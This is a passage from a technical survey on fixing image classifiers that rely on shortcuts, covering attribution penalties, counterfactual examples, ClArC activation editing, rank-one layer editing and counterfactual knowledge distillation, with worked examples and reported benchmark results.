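loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (Aₙᵢ × ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ²

The first term is the usual classification loss, where ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for class k, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The second term squares the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each marked feature and adds up the results. The third is ordinary weight decay, which keeps the model's weights θ small.

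Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features rather than enlarge those of relevant ones. A relevant feature can rightly have a small gradient when the model is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the features marked as irrelevant, because people's masks can be imprecise.

Gradient descent reduces the whole sum, so it accepts a worse fit to the labels whenever the penalty falls by more. A linear model shows the trade. Suppose the label y has mean zero and variance 1, feature x₁ is y plus independent noise of the same variance, and the shortcut x₂ equals y exactly in the training data. The model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so the gradient for x₂ is w₂, and with squared error the average loss is

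(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² + λw₂²

The last column of the table gives the error when x₂ keeps its variance but no longer has any connection with y.

| λ | w₁ | w₂ | Error while the shortcut holds | Error once it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without the penalty, the model does not use x₁, and once the shortcut fails its error is higher than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. If the validation data contained the same shortcut, choosing λ by validation error would give λ = 0. Ross and colleagues therefore recommend raising the penalty weight, λ₁, until the classification loss and the penalty are about the same size. In their test, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference. If λ₁ is far too large, the classification loss has little effect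 on training, and a neural network can end up guessing at random.

Their main image test, Decoy MNIST, puts a grey square in one corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images and is random in the test images. A small network's accuracy was 96% on ordinary digits but 55% on this test, and training with the penalty brought it back to about 96%. On a simpler task, masks for 50 examples (0.2% of the data) were enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, provided every training batch included some of those examples.

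### Penalties on other attributions

Penalizing a gradient requires computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes extra memory and time. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used contextual decomposition instead. This method splits the output of each layer into a part β from a chosen group of features and a part γ from everything else. At the last layer, β is the group's score, and the penalty is λ|β − target|, with a target of zero for an irrelevant group. The network computes β in an ordinary forward pass, so an engineer can freeze the early layers and retrain the last few with little computation.

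Scoring groups also makes it possible to penalize a feature that has no fixed location, such as colour. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. They then penalized the scores of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. Accuracy rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. Guessing would give 10%, so the repair was far from complete. The method also needs its own rules for each type of layer, and *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) warns that this could make it difficult or impossible to use with attention-based networks.

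Other teams have penalized Grad-CAM scores, which suits shortcuts that cover a large region. In *Right for Better Reasons*, Shao, Skryagin and colleagues instead constrained influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction.

Another weakness of gradient penalties is that they apply only at the training examples. Suppose the tag in every training picture is either black (0) or white (1), and a network predicts "horse" whenever the tag's brightness exceeds 0.5. The output is flat around 0 and around 1, so the penalty is zero even though the tag determines every prediction.

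Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this by penalizing the largest gradient anywhere near the example:

loss = classification loss + λ × max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all changes ξ with ‖ξ‖ < ε

Here m is the mask and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so only the marked features change. The search would reach the jump in the tag example with ε = 0.6 but not with ε = 0.1. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a neural network. One version of the method tries random changes, another searches with gradient steps, and a third, the certified version, calculates an upper bound by passing ranges of values through the network.

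The table gives average and worst group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Certified version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9 / 22.4 | 92.2 / 85.4 | 97.0 / 94.7 |
| Skin lesions | 82.0 / 51.7 | 72.5 / 63.0 | 85.4 / 71.5 |
| Plant leaves | 70.8 / 52.5 | 74.5 / 64.8 | 82.7 / 82.3 |

The random version did even better on skin lesions (87.3 and 78.2), but on plants it did worse on average than the gradient penalty. The paper gives no certified results for its two largest networks, so the method with the best results may not be available for a large model.

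Ghitu and colleagues also found that, with weight decay held fixed, reducing the share of training examples with masks hardly changed worst-group accuracy for any method that used weight decay. They suspect that weight decay, which contains no information about the shortcut, accounts for much of the older penalties' success, or at least that those penalties don't work without it. The certified version needed no weight decay. In tests with damaged masks, enlarging a mask until it covered relevant features did the most harm, and shrinking it did little. For an engineer with a limited budget, a few tight masks are therefore better than many loose ones.

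### Turning a correction into new examples

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) describes a program that corrects a model by adding examples to its training data. The program picks an example, predicts its label and shows a person the LIME explanation. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation includes something irrelevant, the person marks that part. For each marked part, the program makes c copies of the example, changing only that part and keeping the label. It then retrains the model with the copies included. With three marked words and c = 5, one document produces 15 new ones.

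A linear classifier shows why adding corrected copies of training examples can reduce reliance on a shortcut. Suppose the positive example (1, 1) must score at least 1, so w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and training picks the smallest weights that satisfy this. Those weights are (0.5, 0.5), so half the score comes from the shortcut x₂. Adding a copy of the example with x₂ changed to −1 and the same label also requires w₁ − w₂ ≥ 1. The smallest weights are then (1, 0), so x₂ no longer affects the score.

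This approach needs no gradients, so it also works for decision trees. The choice of replacement matters. Teso and Kersting suggest random values, some alternative value, or the same part taken from other examples of the same class. If every picture in a class carries the same tag, taking the replacement from that class would only swap one copy of the tag for another. Explanations can be very poor early in training, so Teso and Kersting advise waiting a few rounds before showing them to anyone.

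Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, compared the two approaches on pictures of clothing with grey squares in the corners. Test accuracy was 48% without correction, 82% with one altered copy of each training picture, and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also gave 85%. The simulated corrections marked every irrelevant part, which real people wouldn't manage.

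### A plant-disease classifier

Schramowski and colleagues also repaired a model on a real task. They photographed discs cut from healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves, using an ordinary colour camera and a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths. The classifier was 99% accurate on the hyperspectral images. Its Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted leaf tissue in the healthy samples, but in the infected ones they highlighted the agar gel the discs lay on. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves, so the classifier was using a signal that wouldn't exist in a field.

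A plant biologist judged that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the team could mask it in every image. They then retrained the classifiers with a penalty on the gradients at the last convolutional layer. The hyperspectral heatmaps moved onto the tissue and often onto the disease spots. Accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on the hyperspectral images and from 89% to 87% on the colour images. The colour model still relied partly on the background under every setting the team tried.

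Because they had no test images without the shortcut, the team filled the background of the hyperspectral ones with constant values.

| Background in the test images | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Average colour of the non-tissue regions | 81% | 87% |
| Average colour of the whole images | 50% | 82% |

These are balanced accuracies for two classes, so guessing would give 50%. The second and third rows are better evidence that the model changed than the heatmaps are. But the repaired model still lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed, so either it still used the gel a little or the flat backgrounds themselves lowered its accuracy.

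The same team penalized attribution to the copyright tag in the PASCAL VOC horse pictures. Afterwards the heatmaps no longer highlighted the tag, and accuracy on five classes fell from 78% to 73%. The drop could mean that the model lost a useful shortcut or that the penalty damaged it in other ways. Testing the model on the same pictures with and without the tag would have distinguished these explanations.

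### Annotation costs, and removing the shortcut instead

In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) put the price of crowd work at 1.2 cents to label an image and 3.6 cents to draw a box on it, so an image with both costs four times as much as one with only a label. They trained networks to distinguish drawings of foxes from drawings of cats, with and without boxes around the part of the head that differs. If the images themselves are free, their results can be used to compare training with and without boxes by price.

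| Training data | Cost | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 images with labels and boxes | $4.80 | 79.9% |
| 500 images with labels only | $6.00 | 75.4% |
| 1,000 images with labels and boxes | $48.00 | 90.3% |
| 1,500 images with labels only | $18.00 | 88.1% |

The boxes were worth their cost when there were few images, but with larger sets of images they added only about two points and more than doubled the cost. Boxes drawn by a radiologist would cost far more than 3.6 cents.

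Masks for a known shortcut can take much less work to make, because one rule may cover the whole dataset, as it did for the gel. Rieger and colleagues used such a rule on 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Their program divided each photograph into segments and marked those whose colour was far from that of typical Caucasian skin. An engineer should check the masks from a rule like this, since it might mark darker skin as a patch.

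If a program can find the shortcut that easily, it can also remove it. Tao and Shokri argue that removing a known shortcut and training on clean data is simpler and more effective than penalizing the model for using it. The skin-lesion study made that comparison by also training a model without the images that contained patches. The results below are for test images without patches. F1 combines the share of cancers that the model detects with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct.

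| Training | Area under the ROC curve | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All images, no penalty | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| No images with patches | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| All images, gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| All images, contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 |

Removing the images with patches achieved half of the best method's gain in area under the curve and three-fifths of its gain in F1, even though it discarded about half of the benign images. It also needed no new training method. The gradient penalty made the model worse, but memory limits prevented Rieger and colleagues from tuning it properly.

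Removing a shortcut from the training data also has limits. Clark and colleagues found that cat and dog classifiers trained without watermarks still did worse when watermarks appeared mostly on dogs, while classifiers trained with watermarks spread evenly over both classes didn't. If the shortcut will still appear after deployment, balancing it across the classes is therefore safer than removing it.

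Deleting a feature does not remove the information that other features carry about it. Rieger and colleagues trained models to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model wrongly marked 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high risk. Removing race from the inputs barely changed these rates (44% and 23%). Adding a penalty that pushed the model to use race more, so that it could learn how other features differ between the groups, lowered the rates to 39% and 20%.

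### When only the heatmap improves

A network trained with an attribution penalty can lower its attribution score while still using the shortcut, as in the example of the black and white tags. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, compared six correction methods and checked each repaired model with three attribution methods. The middle columns below show, in percent, how much attribution fell on the wrong region of skin-lesion images.

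| Training | Gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 88.4 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 | 88.1 |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 | 88.4 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 25.5 | 5.4 | 67.4 | 87.9 |

The Grad-CAM penalty removed nearly all attribution to the wrong region from the Grad-CAM heatmaps, but LIME still assigned 34.7% of its attribution there. After the contextual decomposition penalty, the Grad-CAM results improved greatly, but the LIME results got slightly worse. An engineer who looked only at Grad-CAM would have judged both repairs successful. Friedrich and colleagues had no version of this dataset without the shortcut, so accuracy could not show whether the repairs had worked.

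Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, examined the same gap in brain scans. They trained networks to recognize three kinds of tumour in 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, with and without an extra term called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency. This term rewards a network when flipping or cropping an image flips or crops its heatmap in the same way. It uses no tumour masks, so the networks were trained without any information about where the tumours were.

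| Measure | Without the term | With it | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% | With |
| Share of the heatmap inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% | With |
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% | With, slightly |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | With |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Without |
| Removal of whole regions (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 | Neither |

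The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, but the three measures of faithfulness gave conflicting results on whether the heatmaps described the model any better. The insertion and deletion differences were smaller than the variation between the five splits of the data, so they may be noise. Akter and colleagues used one random seed, one network design and one dataset, and didn't measure the consistency that the extra term was meant to produce.

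For pituitary tumours, both networks were over 94% accurate, but at most about 5% of the heatmap lay inside the tumour. Earlier work had found that the tumour types in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour. A doctor shown the new heatmaps might reasonably conclude that the network had learned to examine tumours, but the experiment didn't test this. Because the training used no masks, the study provides only indirect evidence about penalties that use them.

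Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, argue that consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps need not mean that a network relies on the same evidence. Instead of using Grad-CAM, they find the important regions by showing and hiding parts of the picture, then train the network to keep using the corresponding regions after a flip or rotation. On one network, the insertion score improved by 52.1% and the deletion score by 62.2%, while accuracy fell by 0.28 points. But the training target already favors regions that support the answer when shown and weaken it when hidden, which is close to what those two scores measure. Accuracy on transformed ImageNet pictures is a more independent measure, and it rose by only 0.55 points on one network and 0.33 on another.

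### Whether penalizing wrong reasons teaches right ones

Tao and Shokri object to all penalties on wrong reasons because a network that can no longer use one irrelevant feature, such as the copyright tag, might rely on another, such as the fence behind the horse. They add that the classification loss and the penalty can pull the weights in opposite directions and stall training. Their method alternates between training on the labels and adjusting an added layer so that the features from the whole picture resemble those from the relevant region alone.

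They tested it on 60 photographs of two similar bird species, with a red square added to one species and a green square to the other. On clean test pictures, accuracy was 69.8% with labels only, 73.3% with the gradient penalty and 87.8% with their method. On drawings of triangles, foxes and cats, the penalty often did worse than labels alone. All their training sets had at most 1,500 images, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

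Penalties have nevertheless raised accuracy on data without the shortcut in several larger tests. Friedrich and colleagues found that the gradient penalty raised accuracy on clothing pictures with decoy squares from 58.3% to 89.4%, which matches a network trained without the squares. The plant classifier improved when its background changed, and the certified penalty raised worst-group accuracy on all three datasets in the table above. Rewarding the right region isn't always better than penalizing the wrong one. Of the six methods Friedrich and colleagues tested, the one that rewards the right region using Grad-CAM left the clothing accuracy at 58.2%.

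Tao and Shokri are right that an attribution penalty doesn't guarantee anything about what the model will use instead. Such penalties have mostly succeeded on tasks where the mask covered the entire shortcut and the rest of the image was enough to determine the label. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when a dataset contains several shortcuts, suppressing some can make a model rely more on the others.

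### Evidence to require before accepting the repair

A cleaner heatmap after retraining is weak evidence that the model has been repaired, especially if the heatmap comes from the same attribution method that the penalty used. The engineer needs tests that the training didn't optimize for.

| Test | Result that should block the repair |
|---|---|
| Add, remove and swap the shortcut in new pictures, as before the repair | The outputs still change more than they do after a comparison edit |
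| Measure average and worst group accuracy on data that played no part in choosing λ | Worst group accuracy hasn't risen |
| Retrain with the same weight decay and no penalty | The model does just as well |
| Retrain with the shortcut removed or spread evenly over the classes | The simpler repair does just as well |
| Repeat the training from several random starts | Some of the models still rely on the shortcut |
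| Search the new model's heatmaps, using another attribution method | Edits confirm that it relies on a different shortcut |

Repeated runs matter because results can vary widely. On the plant leaves, worst-group accuracy with the gradient penalty averaged 64.8%, but its standard deviation across runs was 20.6 points, so a single good run could easily have been luck.

The hospital's tag changed the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" on 176 of 200 hand X-rays. If it still changes 120 predictions after retraining, the engineer should reject the repair, even if the tag has vanished from every heatmap. If it changes only five, and a blank patch changes four, the tag has probably lost its influence, but the model may also have lost other abilities. On the skin lesion images, the gradient penalty raised worst group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%.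 Ghitu and colleagues found that the model had become insensitive to the lesion as well as to the patches.

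## Editing a trained model, and how the repairs compare

Attribution penalties need masks and a lot of training. An engineer can sometimes repair a trained model with less by changing how it uses its activations. These are the numbers that the early layers compute from an image and that the later layers use to compute the class scores. If a hospital's tag always shifts the activations in roughly the same direction, the engineer can find that direction and stop the later layers from using it.

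*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of repairs that work this way. The engineer needs images labelled by whether they contain the shortcut, but does not need masks. A direction can also represent a shortcut that has no location, such as brightness or a colour cast.

### Finding the direction

The usual way to find the shortcut's direction is to train a linear classifier to separate activations with the shortcut from those without it, then use its weights. But the weights can differ from the true direction, for the same reason that a suppressor variable gets a substantial score. Suppose one activation is the tag's signal plus noise, and a second is the same noise alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to remove the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). Pasting a tag onto a picture changes only the first activation,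 so the true direction is (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the weights.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, recommend using the covariance between the activations and the labels instead:

v = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄)

Here a(x) is the list of activations for image x, t is 1 if the image contains the shortcut and 0 if it doesn't, and the bars mark averages. In the example, the noise is unrelated to the tag, so its entry averages to about zero.

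To test this, they planted artifacts in three datasets and measured how adding the artifact to an image changed VGG-16's activations. The covariance direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change, where 1 means the same direction. Directions from linear classifiers scored below 0.6. On these datasets, heatmaps highlighted the artifact whichever direction the team used, so a convincing heatmap is poor evidence that the engineer has found the right direction.

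Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, found a weaker match with other artifacts. Covariance directions computed from ordinary images scored 0.56 for a green box in synthetic bird images and 0.47 for a light reflection in skin photographs. Computing them from pairs of the same image with and without the artifact raised the scores to 0.82 and 0.62. Engineers who can paste the artifact into images should probably use such pairs.

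### Projecting the direction out

Projective ClArC, or P-ClArC, inserts an extra step between two layers of the network:

h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

The direction v has length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. The formula subtracts vᵀ(a − z), the image's distance from that average along v. Every image then has the same position along v, so later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart.

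The projection does no harm if every useful feature is at right angles to v. Suppose instead that v = (0.6, 0.8), z = (0, 0), and the first activation records stripes, which the model needs to recognize zebras. A zebra picture without the shortcut has activations (2, 0). Its distance along v is 1.2, so the formula changes the activations to (1.28, −0.96). This removes 36% of the stripe signal and changes the second activation from 0 to a spurious −0.96. In general, the projection removes a share of a valid feature equal to the squared cosine of the angle between that feature and v.

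Bareeva and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that recognizes horses partly by show-jumping hurdles. Hurdles are striped, so suppressing the model's response to them can also make it worse at telling horses from zebras. A more accurate direction wouldn't solve this completely, because the same feature can be a shortcut for one class and a valid reason for another.

Bareeva and colleagues therefore apply the projection only under certain conditions, such as when the model predicts "horse" or when a separate detector finds a hurdle. In tests on synthetic birds and skin lesions, they reported less damage to valid features while reliance on the shortcuts stayed low. The repair depends on the condition being accurate, because the shortcut stays in place when the detector misses a hurdle.

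### Penalizing sensitivity to the direction

Right Reason ClArC, or RR-ClArC, retrains the later layers with an additional penalty:

penalty = λ(∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

The gradient shows how the class scores f(a) respond to small changes in the activations, and multiplying it by v gives the response along the shortcut's direction. If the later layers compute 3a₁ + 4a₂ and v is (0, 1), the response is 4 and the penalty is 16λ, so training shrinks the weight on a₂. P-ClArC would keep that weight at 4 and hold a₂ at its average for clean images.

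The list m has one entry per class. Setting the entry for "horse" to 1 and the entry for "zebra" to 0 confines the repair to horses, which Dreyer and colleagues consider an advantage over P-ClArC. The engineer has to freeze the earlier layers, or the shortcut could move to a direction that the penalty doesn't cover. As with penalties on pixels, the gradient describes only small changes near the training examples.

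### Rewriting one layer from a clean copy

An engineer may have only one or two faulty pictures and a cleaned copy of each. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use such pairs to edit the weights of a single layer at a time. They treat the layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is what the layer receives, and its value is Wk, where W is the layer's table of weights. The edit makes the faulty picture's key k* produce the value that the clean copy produces:

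W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

K contains the keys from the training images, and an optimizer finds Λ. The added term is a table formed from only two lists of numbers, so the method is called rank-one editing.

The factor C⁻¹ limits how much the edit changes the layer's other outputs. Suppose a clean picture has the key (1, 0) and the value 2, and its copy with a watermark has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 5. The weights (2, 4.75) produce both values. With these two keys in K, C⁻¹k* is (0, 1.25), which is at right angles to the clean key, so the edit can't change the clean picture's value. Setting Λ to −3 gives the weights (2, 1), and both pictures now produce 2. With thousands of keys, the edit can't preserve every other value exactly, but it keeps the overall change small.

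Yang and colleagues use attributions to choose which layer to edit. They compute Integrated Gradients for every internal layer, with the faulty picture as the baseline and the clean copy as the input. By completeness, each layer's scores add up to the same difference in output, so the layers can be compared. They combine each layer's scores with the direction C⁻¹k* and edit the layer with the largest result. They repeat this until the remaining difference is small enough or the model has lost too much accuracy. To save time, they approximate the integral with two points instead of the usual 20 to 300, so the scores are rough.

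They tested the method on three kinds of fault. In a Trojaned model, a logo makes the network assign almost any picture to one class, and they measured how often this succeeds. In a model with a shortcut, the logo appears on many training pictures of one class, and they measured how many percentage points more accurate the model is on pictures with the logo than on clean ones. The skin-lesion test uses coloured patches instead of a logo. The third fault is feature leakage, which occurs when a network that reads handwritten digits also gives weight to an uninformative block above or below the digit. It has its own measure and isn't in the table. With one clean copy, the leakage score fell from 3.60 to 2.42, or to 2.66 when the team edited only the last layer.

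| Fault and dataset | Clean copies | No repair | Edit the last layer | Edit the layers that attributions pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Trojan, ImageNet | 1 | 87.2% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Shortcut, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5.6 points | 2.2 points | 1.9 points |
| Shortcut, ImageNet | 1 | 10.4 points | 6.3 points | 4.2 points |
| Shortcut, skin lesions | 10 | 26.0 points | 4.5 points | 1.5 points |

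Editing the model with a single clean copy is effective against the Trojan, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on one clean copy left the CIFAR-10 Trojan working 73% of the time. The edit hardly affected overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 (93.67% before and 93.65% after) but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 69.1% to 66.8%. With 20 clean copies, ImageNet accuracy was 68.8% and the Trojan worked 0.1% of the time.

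Most of the improvement comes from the edit itself rather than from using attributions to choose the layer. Editing the last layer without computing attributions achieved about 88% of the full method's gain on skin lesions and 98% on the ImageNet Trojan, but only 67% on the ImageNet shortcut. To check the choice of layer, Yang and colleagues edited each layer separately and ranked the results. The layer chosen using attributions ranked first in four of five ResNet-18 networks, four of five ResNet-34 networks and half of the EfficientNet-B4 networks. That is much better than picking at random among 8 to 16 layers, but the sample is small.

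The edit also can't teach the model anything new, because it only makes the model treat faulty pictures the way it already treats clean ones. On skin lesions, accuracy before the repair was 87.5% with patches and 61.5% without them. After the repair, it was 62.5% with patches and 61.0% without. The model stopped benefiting from the patches but got no better at recognizing lesions.

The same experiments include an extreme case of damage from projection. On CIFAR-10, P-ClArC with 20 clean copies almost closed the gap between pictures with and without the logo, but accuracy on the affected class's clean pictures fell from 94.4% to 16.9%. Yang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, and better settings might have done less harm. Still, an engineer who checked only the gap would have missed the loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

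### Having an expert relabel altered images

Bender and colleagues' counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds training data instead. It uses counterfactuals, which are realistic versions of an image changed just enough to alter the model's answer. It doesn't use attribution scores at any stage.

1. Train an image generator on the available pictures.
2. For each picture, have the generator alter it until the classifier changes its answer.
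3. Show the original and the altered picture to an expert, who decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the altered picture to the training data with its original label. If it has, discard it.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

With the unrepaired doctor and nurse classifier, the generator might turn a female nurse into a "doctor" by giving her a man's face without changing her uniform. The expert would say the picture still shows a nurse, and the training set would gain a male nurse. Selvaraju and colleagues made the same correction with real photographs, but only after heatmaps had led them to suspect the stereotype. The expert in CFKD needs to recognize a nurse but doesn't have to know what shortcut the classifier uses.

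CFKD can create examples for a group with no real images. The ClArC methods can't do this when no class contains images both with and without the shortcut. CFKD can also be used to choose between repaired models without group labels. The engineer alters the validation images in the same way and counts how often the expert agrees that the class has changed. A model that still relies on the shortcut will score poorly.

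CFKD's results depend heavily on the generator. On Camelyon17 tissue images from two hospitals, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% with SCE, a generator from the same research group. With three other generators, accuracy stayed at 55.3% or fell to around 50%.

### Nine versions of five datasets

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with two repairs that use no explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, on a set with equal numbers of images from every group. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) trains the whole network while giving more weight to the groups with the highest loss.

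The five datasets and their shortcuts were:

- synthetic squares, with the brightness of the background
- smiling and unsmiling faces, with the opacity of a watermark
- blond and non-blond people, with the person's sex
- Camelyon17, with the colour of each hospital's staining
- ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with the follicle's size

The follicle images kept their natural mix. Each of the other four datasets had two versions of 1,000 images. In both versions, 2% of one class had the shortcut. In the other class, 98% had it in the first version and 50% in the second. Each minority group in these eight versions had eight training images and two validation images, which is a harsh test but close to what an engineer may face with a rare disease.

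The table averages the published results over the nine versions. Every method except CFKD received the correct group label for each image.

| Method | Average group accuracy | Worst group accuracy | Versions with the best average group accuracy | Smallest change in average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% | – | – |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 68.8% | 35.8% | 1 | −1.2 points |
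| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 0 | +0.3 points |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 0 | +0.9 points |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 2 | −0.3 points |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% | 6 | 0.0 points |

CFKD was best in six of the nine versions and second in two others. It was also the only method that helped much when the shortcut was a person's sex, raising average group accuracy from 76.2% to 87.2% in one version, where no other method passed 78.6%. It failed only on one version of Camelyon17, where average group accuracy stayed at 75.4% and worst group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images and couldn't tell what had gone wrong. CFKD also needed the most computation. P-ClArC usually finished in a minute or two, and Group DRO needed up to two hours.

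#### When nobody supplies the group labels

Engineers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender also tried to produce them with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine versions, even though they knew what the shortcut was. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps.

SpRAy labelled the squares almost perfectly. For one version of the smiling faces, it put 30 images in a minority group that really had ten, and only 20% of those 30 were labelled correctly. On one version of Camelyon17, it grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in one class. On the hair-colour data, it often grouped them by background colour. The bar and the background colour may be real shortcuts too, but a repair based on them wouldn't fix the shortcut the team had planted.

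This table averages average group accuracy over the five versions with usable labels.

| Method | Correct group labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Without repair, the average was 63.7%, so even imperfect labels helped. But some results got worse, which the averages don't show. With SpRAy labels, for example, RR-ClArC lowered average group accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 68.8%.

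#### Choosing a model with two examples

Each repair has settings, such as the layer to edit or the size of λ, and the engineer has to use validation data to choose among the resulting models. If that data has only two images from a minority group, a model's measured accuracy on the group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right half the time will get both images right in a quarter of cases. If an engineer tries 20 settings that all produce such models, and their results are independent, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one model gets both images right.

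This probably hurt RR-ClArC the most, because it has many settings and small changes to them can alter the result drastically. On the smiling faces with SpRAy labels, the model that Delzer and Bender selected had an average group accuracy of 57.0%. Another of their 20 highest-ranked models would have come close to the best result obtained with correct labels, but they could not have identified it from the validation scores. Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO have fewer settings, so there are fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by luck.

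### How fair the comparison is

Unlike the other methods, CFKD had help from an "expert", a second network trained on a version of the data in which all four groups were the same size. Such a network is a convenient substitute for a person in an experiment, but an engineer who had one could use it in place of the faulty model. Bender and colleagues also tested a human expert on the squares, with a weaker shortcut, and the repair still worked, though not as well as with the network.

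The method also takes considerable expert work. The team generated four altered pictures for each of the 1,000 originals, so each round requires 4,000 judgements. At ten seconds each, these would take one person about 11 hours. The same person could label all 1,000 originals for a known shortcut in a quarter of that time, and the other methods could use those labels.

Deep Feature Reweighting's developers recommend retraining the last layer on images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender used 32 of the original training images, eight from each group, to give all methods the same data. The networks already classified almost all of these correctly, so there was little left to learn from them. On the follicles, where each group had 93 images and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, Deep Feature Reweighting raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only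 to CFKD's 83.9%.

Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was used to repair one that had already fitted its training data. It also did poorly in a test by Yang and colleagues on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to only 63.6%, while rank-one editing with ten clean copies reached 69.2%. Delzer and Bender note that earlier work reported significant gains for Group DRO on the same dataset, so both comparisons may understate how well it can work.

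The comparison isn't independent either. Bender developed CFKD, and Delzer co-wrote the 2025 paper about it. CFKD's scores on five of the nine versions are identical in the two papers, but Deep Feature Reweighting's scores differ. On one version of Camelyon17, Deep Feature Reweighting reached 71.9% in the 2025 paper and 63.2% in the 2026 one, starting from 55.3% in both. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little. CFKD's 11-point lead on one version of the smiling faces is harder to dismiss, but CFKD still had a better-informed expert.

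### What the attributions contributed

Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally beat the others, but this result is not about heatmaps. The ClArC methods used no pixel scores when they were given correct group labels. P-ClArC needs only activations and labels, RR-ClArC also needs a gradient along one internal direction, and CFKD uses altered images.

SpRAy used attributions to produce group labels. Those labels also improved Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO, so an engineer can use heatmaps to find the groups and then choose a repair that doesn't use explanations. Correcting the labels by hand would probably help more than switching to another attribution method, since every repair did better on average with correct labels.

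CFKD's gains come from correct labels on pictures chosen to expose the classifier's weaknesses, not from new images alone. When Bender and colleagues used the same generator to produce ordinary variations of the training pictures, without targeting those weaknesses, average group accuracy on the smiling faces rose from 51.3% to 63.1%, compared with 79.6% for CFKD. The ordinary variations made no difference on three of the five datasets. When CFKD was run with random answers in place of the expert's, the repaired model did no better than guessing.

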